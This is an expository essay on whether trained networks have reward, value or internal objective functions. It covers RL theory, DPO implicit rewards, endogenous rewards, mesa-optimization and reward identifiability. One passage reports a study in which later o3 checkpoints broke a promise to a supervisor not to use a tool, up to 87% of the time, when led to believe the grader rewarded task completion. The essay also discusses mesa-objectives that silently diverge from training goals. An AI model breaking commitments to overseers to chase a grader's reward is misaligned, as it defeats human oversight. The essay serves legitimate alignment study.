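# When Does a Trained Network Have a Reward or Value Function?

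## Reward, value and policy, and what it means for a network to have one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. People who work with these systems, including language models trained partly this way, often say that a trained network "has" a reward function, a value function, a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) or a goal. Sometimes they are only describing what the network does, using the vocabulary of rewards. At other times they mean that something inside the network ranks outcomes and steers its choices, which is a claim about mechanism and could be false.

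### Policy, reward and value

At each step the system is in some state s and takes some action a. A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it alone fixes how the system behaves. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or outcome. Rewards arrive over time, so the theory adds them into a return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

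A value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s if the system follows a given policy from there on. An action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the system takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A state that gives no reward itself can still have a high value because it leads to one that does.

An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other move gives 0, a move left from cell 1 leaves the agent in place, and the discount is 0.9. The best policy is to go right everywhere. Under this policy, cell 4 has value 1 because the next step gives the reward. Cell 3 is one step further back, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the same way, cell 2 has value 0.81 and cell 1 has value 0.729.

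| Cell | Value | Action-value of going right | Action-value of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 |

These values depend on both the policy and the rewards. For a system that chose every move by tossing a fair coin, cell 4 would be worth only about 0.71 and cell 1 about 0.27.

Now suppose two networks move through this corridor. The lookup network stores "go right" for each cell and nothing else. The planning network stores how much each cell is worth (1 for cell 5, 0 for the others) and a map of where each move leads. Before it moves, it sets all values to zero and works backwards. One pass over the map gives cell 4 the value 1, another gives cell 3 the value 0.9, and after four passes it has the whole column of values in the table. It then compares the two action-values in its current cell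 and takes the action with the larger one.

Both networks always move right in every cell, so someone who sees only the moves cannot tell them apart. Yet it seems natural to say that the planning network has a reward function, and rather strained to say that the lookup network has one.

### Functions that engineers build in

Some systems clearly have a reward or value function because engineers deliberately built one in. Language models are a useful example. The model itself is a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the output is a probability for every possible token.

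To train a language model on human judgements, developers often build a separate network, the reward model. They take a language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and train the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT, according to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the training data are people's choices between pairs of responses. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and if A's score is 2 higher, the probability is about 88%.

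PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, adds a critic, a network that estimates the expected return from the current state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes its use as a baseline. The algorithm compares the reward received with the critic's forecast and makes actions that did better than forecast more likely. According to *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), PPO training of a language model typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference policy, which is used to keep the policy being trained from drifting too far from it.

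Only the policy goes on to answer users. Developers discard the critic when training ends (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking the Critic*). Many recent reasoning models never had a critic, because their developers compute the baseline from several responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization, another common method, also drops the separate reward model, though one can still compute an "implicit reward" from the policy's own probabilities.

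Even a value function that exists by design is an estimate with errors. Li and colleagues trained a critic on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0 otherwise, and no discount. The value of a half-written answer is then the probability that it will end up correct. Given a right and a wrong answer drawn at random from the converged policy, the critic scored the right one higher about 96% of the time. Part of that accuracy came from recognising hard problems, and the figure was about 84% when both answers were attempts at the same problem. The critic also scored longer answers lower, even among answers with the same outcome, and a policy they trained on its raw score stopped reasoning altogether.

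They then froze the critic, corrected its score for length, reduced the score to pass or fail, and used the result as the only reward for further training. This worked as well as training against checked answers. The same network was a value function in one run and the source of the reward in the next, which suggests that "reward" and "value" describe how an algorithm uses a number more than they describe a kind of network.

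Some systems use such a function when they act. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned these games without being given their rules. One part of the network turns the position into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts move probabilities and a value for each hidden state. To choose a move, the program runs a tree search over predicted continuations and uses the network's predictions to decide which lines to extend. It runs 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari, then favours the moves the search visited most.

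MuZero is a large-scale version of the planning network in the corridor example, except that it had to learn its values. Its search therefore ranks moves by the network's own predictions, and the actual score influences those predictions through training.

MuZero still played Atari games well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation, so that the policy output alone chose the move. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. Without search, the network outputs only moves, and we can no longer tell from the design whether it evaluates anything before choosing them. The same is true of a deployed language model. Its policy may have shared layers with a critic during training, so traces of a value estimate could survive, but a network can need a value estimate to learn without needing one to act.

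### Training reward and internal objective

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, argued in an influential essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), that we cannot infer that a network seeks reward from the fact that its developers trained it to get reward. His argument concerns methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly. These methods use the training reward in a formula that changes the network's parameters, which strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. The network need not receive the reward as an input.

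Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The computations active at those moments are mostly about trash, and the update strengthens them. This process need not make the robot aim at button presses, even though the presses were the reward. The lookup network is a clearer example. If it starts with random entries and we reward each run that reaches cell 5, the entries will drift towards "go right". If we then remove the reward, the network still moves right, and it contains no record of the reward for reaching cell 5.

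One objection is that training selects for networks that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that natural selection favoured reproductive fitness without producing creatures that aim at it, and that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training. Another objection is that convergence theorems guarantee that certain algorithms reach an optimal policy for the reward. Turner accepts the theorems but denies that real training meets their conditions, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. One early objection to the essay was that developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. This is true, but it is consistent with the narrower conclusion that high reward in training does not show that the network represents reward. Turner's bolder claim, that trained agents will not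 come to care primarily about reward, is a forecast, and the argument is not strong enough to establish it.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already introduced terms for this gap. The base objective is the criterion the learning algorithm uses to select among networks, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. A trained network may itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents, called the mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is the one that the system's behaviour appears to optimise, or more formally the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from observed behaviour) would recover.

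In "Risks from Learned Optimization", whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure", not of its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it is not an optimizer. It has a behavioural objective only in the trivial sense that we can define a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. The two corridor networks can share a base objective, and they share a behavioural objective in the corridor, but only the planning network has a mesa-objective.

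A mesa-objective can also differ from the base objective without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, but they can earn different rewards in mazes with blue doors and other red objects.

Their definition is strict, and in a footnote they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. "Internal objective" is a looser term. It means a part of a network's computation that ranks outcomes and that the network uses to select its actions, whether or not it uses search.

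Turner's argument does not rule out that a network's internal objective could be the training reward itself. This is most likely in language models, because they are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Turner set that case aside in 2022 but has since granted that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores outputs) rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The model then had to promise a supervisor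 not to use a tool that it needed for its task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards task completion, and 9% after training on those in which it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

That is decent evidence that beliefs about the grader had come to drive this model's choices. It does not show whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately do not draw that distinction. The effect did not appear when vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3.

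### Four readings of "it has a reward function"

On the descriptive reading, a network has a reward function if its behaviour is optimal, or nearly optimal, for some reward function. Such a function is a reward description, and it implies nothing about what happens inside the network. "1 for entering cell 5" describes the lookup network and the planning network equally well. Supporting the claim in this sense requires a record of the network's behaviour and some arithmetic.

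The predictive reading also requires the description to forecast what the system will do in situations not used to fit it. Suppose a builder adds a door from cell 1 straight into cell 5. In cell 2, turning back is now worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and carrying on is still worth 0.81, so the description forecasts that the system will turn back. The planning network does so if the door is on its map, but the lookup network keeps walking right. The evidence is still behaviour, but it must be new behaviour, forecast before it is observed.

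The common-cause reading is the first to make a claim about the inside of the network, namely that a single quantity there is responsible for many of its choices. The lookup network has no such quantity, only separate entries. A direction network that stored one number, +1, and used it in every cell would have one, since changing the number to −1 would make the network go left everywhere. Consistent choices may hint at a common cause, but many separate rules can also produce them, so the way to test for one is to intervene on the quantity and see which choices change.

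Under the internal-objective reading, the quantity must also rank outcomes, and the network must use that ranking to choose its actions. The direction network doesn't meet this condition because its number doesn't rank outcomes. Moving the worth of 1 from cell 5 to cell 3 shows the difference between the two networks. The planning network then heads for cell 3 from both sides, right from cell 2 and left from cell 4, and no setting of the direction network's single number can make it do that. A simple reversal of direction wouldn't show the difference, because the planning network also reverses if someone swaps the worths of cells 1 and 5.

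## Why any policy can be described as maximising some reward

Every network has a reward function under the descriptive reading, because every policy is optimal for some reward. The proof is short, and a refined version of it underlies several well-known papers whose titles suggest that language models contain hidden reward functions.

### Two trivial constructions

If the reward is 0 for every action in every state, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal. This includes the planning network, the lookup network, a network that always moves left, and a policy that chooses actions by flipping a coin.

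The other construction, which gives a bottle cap its behavioural objective, assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else. This usually singles out the system's policy, but it fails in the corridor of five cells. An agent that walks right from cell 1, as the system does, collects four rewards of 1, worth 3.44 after discounting, and then the episode ends. An agent that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 forever collects a 1 on every other move, which is worth 5.26. Assigning 0 to what the system does and −1 to anything else fixes the problem. The system's return is then 0, which no policy can beat, and any policy that departs from the system's in a state it reaches does worse.

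This works for systems that always do the same thing in the same state. Suppose instead that a network picks left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. If either earned more, the best policy would be to pick it every time, so the network is optimal only if left and right earn the same. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so strictly speaking it is optimal only for rewards under which all possible responses to a prompt earn the same. To find a reward that favours some responses over others, we have to change what "optimal" means.

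### A softer construction

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the frozen reference policy. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy π should then maximise

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from π_ref.

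This problem has an exact solution. Define a policy π_r by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

If we put this expression for r into the objective, the reference policy cancels and the objective becomes β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term is the same for every policy. The second term is zero when π equals π_r and negative otherwise, so π_r is the single best policy.

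The same formula can also be used to get a reward from a policy. Any policy π is the unique optimum of the penalised objective when the reward is β ln(π/π_ref), where π_ref is any reference policy that allows the same responses and β is any positive number. This is called the implicit reward. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the optimum, because it changes the reward of every response to that prompt equally. The derivation doesn't require the policy to have been trained on a reward.

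Here is the formula applied to the network that picks left with probability 0.8.

| Reference probability of left | β | Implicit reward of left | Implicit reward of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.047 | −0.092 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network is the same in every row. With an even reference, the implicit reward for left is higher than for right by 1.39 when β = 1, and by a tenth of that when β = 0.1. If the reference picks left with probability 0.9, the implicit reward is higher for right, even though the network picks right only one time in five. If the reference is a copy of the network, the implicit reward is constant again.

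If the reference is an earlier version of the network, training has lowered the probability of left from 0.9 to 0.8. The implicit reward reflects the direction of that change, so it favours right even though left is still more likely. Because the reward compares two networks, the current network has no particular implicit reward until someone chooses a reference and a β.

### Language models as secret reward models

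Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula into a training method, usually abbreviated to DPO. A reward model's predicted preference, σ(r(A) − r(B)), depends only on the difference between two scores, so when both responses answer the same prompt, the term β ln Z(x) drops out. That is fortunate, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and costs too much to compute. What remains is

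P(A preferred to B) = σ( β ln(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β ln(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)) )

Developers can now adjust the policy directly until these probabilities match people's recorded choices, without reinforcement learning. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the method can represent any preferences that a reward model could express. They treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and show that under mild assumptions every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β ln(π/π_ref).

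The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The translation also works in the other direction. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) assume that a person comparing two texts picks each in proportion to its probability under some private distribution. They prove that an ideally trained reward model is then the logarithm of this distribution, up to a constant, and remark that one could equally say that a reward model secretly learns a distribution. If a distribution and a reward model can each be rewritten as the other, the rewriting does not show which of them a system computes.

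DPO treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the result to single tokens. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and scales the results so that they add up to 1. A policy that is optimal under the penalised objective has the same form, with action-values in place of logits. We can therefore simply read the logits as action-values and solve for the reward:

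Q(s, a) = the logit of token a after text s

V(s) = β ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β), summed over all tokens a

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) − β ln π_ref(a|s)

Here s′ is the text after adding token a, and V is 0 once the response is complete. The last line gives a reward for every token, and the model is optimal for that reward by construction. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal "soft" action-value function for some reward.

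Even a network with random weights that produces gibberish can be described as maximising some reward, since it too has logits and a softmax. *From r to Q* acknowledges that the resulting reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. Adding the same number to every logit at one step changes the action-values and the rewards but leaves every probability unchanged, so even the network's complete behaviour does not determine its action-values or rewards.

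### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim of this kind in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that any language model trained by ordinary next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model, which they call the endogenous reward.

Their starting point is a version of inverse reinforcement learning that searches for the action-values Q whose softmax policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. Next-token prediction maximises the same likelihood, with logits where the other method has action-values. A trained model's logits therefore solve the inverse problem, and a formula like the one above turns them into a reward for each token:

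r(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The constant α has the same role as β. When we add up these rewards over a response, each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the next step, leaving only the first value. The total is α times the log-probability of the response, plus a constant for the prompt, so the endogenous reward of a response measures how likely the model is to write it. For responses of equal length, it is also the implicit reward relative to a reference that assigns every token equal probability.

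Li and colleagues prove two theorems about this quantity, both assuming that the training text comes from an expert whose policy is optimal, in the soft sense, for some unknown true reward. First, if the model's log-probabilities are close to the expert's, the preferences computed from the endogenous reward are close to those computed from the true one. Second, if a new policy is trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward, the upper bound on its shortfall from the expert grows in proportion to the length of the response, whereas the bound for the original model grows with the square of the length. Because these are upper bounds, they do not guarantee that the new policy outperforms the original in any given case.

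The meaning of the assumption about the expert depends on what counts as the true reward. Under the softer construction, any source of text is optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of how often it produces each continuation. If that is the true reward, the assumption always holds, and the first theorem shows only that a model that has learned these frequencies knows them. If the true reward is meant to be what people value in an answer, the theorem's conclusion is important, but the assumption is doubtful, because people would have to write better answers more often than worse ones, with a frequency exactly proportional to the exponential of an answer's quality.

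The experiments are relevant to the second interpretation. On RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four purpose-built reward models scored 70.1%. The endogenous reward did much better than that model on chat but worse on mathematics, code and safety. The result is informative because log-probabilities could have been useless for this task. However, the model had already been instruction-tuned, so the score does not show what next-token prediction on raw text achieves by itself.

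Li and colleagues also changed the prompt to ask for the preferences of a particular field. With the prompt for academic work, the endogenous reward picked the preferred academic answer 77% of the time. With the prompt for literature and art, it picked that same answer only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They present this as a strength because users can steer the evaluator. It also means the model has a separate endogenous reward for each prompt, and some of these rank the same answers in opposite orders.

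In a third experiment, reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward raised a mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The original model was already optimal for this reward in the soft sense, so the gain does not show that it had been pursuing the reward imperfectly. Training with the matching bonus for randomness would have left the model unchanged. Without the bonus, the best policy is to give the single most probable response every time, so training strengthens the model's existing tendencies. This probably helps in mathematics because a model's most probable answer is right more often than a random sample. A second round would add nothing, according to the paper.

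Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found that sharpening models for writing by training them on their own log-probabilities made them drift towards predictable, formulaic text, though eight of nine benchmark scores still rose for the main model they tested. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, accept the derivation but object that the signal measures how likely a reasoning step is, not whether it is sound.

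*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives a parallel proof for fine-tuning on demonstrations. It also notes that raw log-probability favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the total, and therefore compares the fine-tuned model with a copy saved halfway through its training. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it means the two papers' methods would assign different rewards to the same network.

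### From "optimal for" to "has"

The argument that these results invite runs as follows:

1. Every policy is optimal for some reward function.
2. Whatever is optimal for a reward function has that reward function.
3. Therefore every network has a reward function.

The constructions show that the first premise is true. We can test the second with a stone on a hillside, which at each moment either stays where it is or rolls. The stone's behaviour is optimal under a reward function that gives 0 for whatever gravity and friction make it do and −1 for anything else, so by the second premise the stone has that reward function. By the same premise it also has a constant reward function, under which rolling uphill would be just as good as what it actually does.

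Restricting the premise to systems that select actions would exclude stones. It would still include the language model with random weights, which selects a token at every step, and the lookup network, which selects moves but has no record of what any outcome is worth.

The argument seems to work only because the word "has" changes its meaning partway through. If having a reward function just means being optimal for one, the second premise is true by definition, and the conclusion repeats the first premise. If it means having an internal objective, the conclusion would be important, but the second premise is false, as the stone example shows. *Generalist Reward Models* makes this shift when it goes from a proof about logits to the claim that generative models have an inherent ability to evaluate their own output.

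### What preference training adds

Defenders of the implicit reward can fairly reply that, unlike the stone's reward, it can be used to learn something new. An implicit reward trained on human preferences can rank answers that were not in its training data, and the ranking is often right. On the predictive reading this is a success, because the ranking could have been wrong. One example in *From r to Q* changes the salary and job title in a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model dropped at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere, even though the training data had only compared whole summaries.

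Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, examined how far this ability goes. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same preferences and loss. The explicit kind is the usual separate reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text. The implicit kind scores text by β ln(π/π_ref).

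One of their tasks involves Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a graph, with a valid cycle as the preferred response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle with an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the explicit model. But when the same policy wrote its own answers, it produced no valid cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on.

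Suppose training raises the probability of a valid cycle from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion and leaves that of an invalid one unchanged. With β = 1, the formula now gives the valid cycle a lead of ln 10, or about 2.3, which is enough to rank the pair correctly, though the network will still almost never write the valid cycle. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can separate right from wrong answers by a margin δ without raising the total probability of right answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

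So an implicit reward can rank answers almost perfectly while the policy it comes from hardly ever produces the ones it ranks highest. The policy can still be optimal, because the penalty for moving away from the reference outweighs the reward. But this gap counts against treating the implicit reward as an internal objective. To calculate the reward, someone has to run both the policy and the reference on the same answer and compare their probabilities. The policy runs alone when it writes an answer, and nothing in its design makes this comparison.

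Another experiment tested whether rewording responses changes how reward models rank them. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Explicit and implicit reward models were both trained to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement, and both learned to rank these perfectly. The researchers then reworded the responses without changing their meaning. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the rewording almost completely reversed their ranking.

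This happens because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of its alternatives, including words that would have meant the same. An update that favours one way of agreeing can therefore make another less likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a related difficulty for token-level rewards in general: even a small change of wording produces a different state, probably one that never occurred in training.

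The rewording test is an extreme case because it used only a handful of fixed responses. Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a large set of chat preferences. The explicit rewards again did better when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects. The defenders are therefore right that preference training stores something useful in the policy, and that the ratio of probabilities is one way to read it out. But that ratio tracks people's preferences better in some cases than in others. In the rewording test, the network's internal representations clearly distinguished agreement from disagreement, since the explicit models relied on them, but the implicit reward did not.

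### Orderings that no reward fits

All the constructions so far fit a reward to one policy at a time. If a reward must also rank other policies correctly, it may not exist.

Suppose a system is in room 1 half the time and room 2 half the time, whatever it does, and can take action A or B in each room. We want it to take different actions in the two rooms and do not mind which action goes with which room. So "A then B" (A in room 1, B in room 2) and "B then A" should both rank above "A in both" and "B in both". The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

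No such reward exists. There are only four rewards to set, one for each action in each room. "A then B" earns two of them, and "B then A" earns the other two. "A in both" and "B in both" also earn all four between them. The two pairs therefore have the same total, so "A then B" and "B then A" cannot each earn more than both of the others.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can capture some tasks of each of three kinds: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, but may pick any direction. No Markov reward makes the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all others. When the researchers drew sets of acceptable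 policies at random in small environments, they found some sets that fitted no reward in nearly every setting they tried. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, if the environment is finite and the policies are deterministic.

The limit depends on what we count as part of the state. If the state on the grid also recorded the agent's first move, a reward could penalise every later move that differed from it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that expanding the state in this way removes the counterexamples in which the value of some policies determines the value of others. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which base rewards on a record of past events, can also express the two-room ordering.

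A single policy still always fits some reward, so the argument about networks remains trivial. But a claim that a network ranks whole ways of behaving by a Markov reward could be wrong, because it rules out orderings like the one for the two rooms. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can fit some reward in each of several environments without fitting any single reward in all of them. A claim that one reward function picks out the right behaviour everywhere can therefore be false even if each environment has a suitable reward.

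## What behaviour can and cannot settle about a reward

Every policy fits at least one reward, and usually a great many. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, therefore has to choose among them, and observing more behaviour does not always help. A reward is identifiable from a source of data if unlimited data from that source would rule out every other reward. Otherwise it is only partially identifiable, meaning that the data can narrow the candidates to a family of rewards but no further, however much is collected.

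### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described the best-known family of this kind. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, with 0 for a state that ends the episode. Then, for every move from a state s to a state s′, add this to the reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁ and s₂, the additions to the return are

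γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The return of every policy from s₀ shifts by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other addition to the reward guarantees this unless we know something about the environment.

Engineers use shaping rewards to speed up learning, but these can produce unwanted behaviour if they don't cancel when the agent returns to where it started. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. If the shaping reward had been based on a potential, the agent would have lost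 as much reward riding away as it gained riding back.

In the corridor, we can use each cell's value under the best policy as its potential, which is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 4, and 0 for cell 5. The reward for entering cell 5 then changes from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. The reward for going right from cell 3 is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the reward for going left from there is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171.

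| Cell | Right, original reward | Right, shaped reward | Left, original reward | Left, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.073 |

Walking to cell 5 now gives a total reward of zero, and no other route gives more, so the value function is zero everywhere. The best policy is still to go right. Under the original reward, we would naturally say that the agent is heading for something good in cell 5. Under the shaped reward, arriving there brings no reward, and the agent is avoiding small penalties for going left. Both descriptions fit its behaviour perfectly.

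Shaping cannot change the difference in action-value between two actions in the same cell. In cell 3, going right has an action-value 0.171 higher than going left under either reward.

### What different observations leave open

How many reward functions remain possible depends on what we observe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works this out for a range of data sources, using several changes to a reward besides shaping. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Redistribution changes the rewards that follow a chance event without changing their average. If a coin toss decides where an action leads, for example, a reward of 1 either way is equivalent to 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Redistribution also allows any reward for a move that cannot happen. The broadest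 family, optimality-preserving transformations, lets us choose a new value function, as long as the actions that were best under the original reward achieve it and all other actions fall short.

Many methods assume that the agent makes mistakes, and that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer than those that lose less. In the usual model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ is the noise level.

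| What we observe | What can still vary | What the data settle |
|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Which actions are best |
| Noisy choices, with a known noise level | Shaping and redistribution | How much better one action is than another in the same state |
| Rankings of gambles over whole episodes | Positive scaling, rewards for unreachable moves, and shaping with equal potentials at all starting states | Ratios of differences between returns |
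| Noisy comparisons of fragments of episodes | Rewards for impossible moves | Every reward the agent could receive |

Noise in an agent's choices helps us work out how much worse one choice is than another. If an agent always goes right from cell 3, we can't tell whether going left would be worse by 0.171 or by 17. If it goes left about 15% of the time, we can work back to 0.171, but only if we know that the noise level λ is 0.1, because doubling both the reward and the noise leads to the same choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, notes this trade-off. The last row of the table also depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form, because we infer the sizes of the differences from the error rates.

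Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show by counting how much a noisy policy leaves open. With n states and k actions, a reward for each state and action consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one per state, and they turn out to be the value function. For any policy that gives every action some probability, we can choose any function v we like, and exactly one reward will make the policy optimal in the soft sense with v as its value function:

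r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v(s′))

The formula for the endogenous reward of a language model is a case of this, with v taken from the logits.

Restricting the form of the reward can remove this freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. Noisy choices identify such a reward up to a constant if only constant potentials produce a shaping term that does not depend on the action. The corridor meets this condition. For the shaping term to be the same for every action in cell 3, cells 2 and 4 must have equal potentials, because both are one move away. The same reasoning applied to the other cells makes all five potentials equal. But this restriction rules out penalties for going left by assumption.

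### Watching the same agent in many environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. In their setting, where episodes never end, adding a constant to every reward or changing the unit, as from dollars to cents, does not change behaviour in any environment, so they treat the results as the same reward. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, and an experimenter can tell these apart by changing the environment.

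In one example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about a square y on the way. If we move the walls, we might find that the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. From that, we could estimate how much the agent values y compared with x.

An experimenter who can make any action lead to any state can recover the whole reward. The experimenter first gives the agent choices between pairs of states until the best and the worst are known. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's position on the scale from worst to best. Since one environment can test many states at once, the number of environments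 needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

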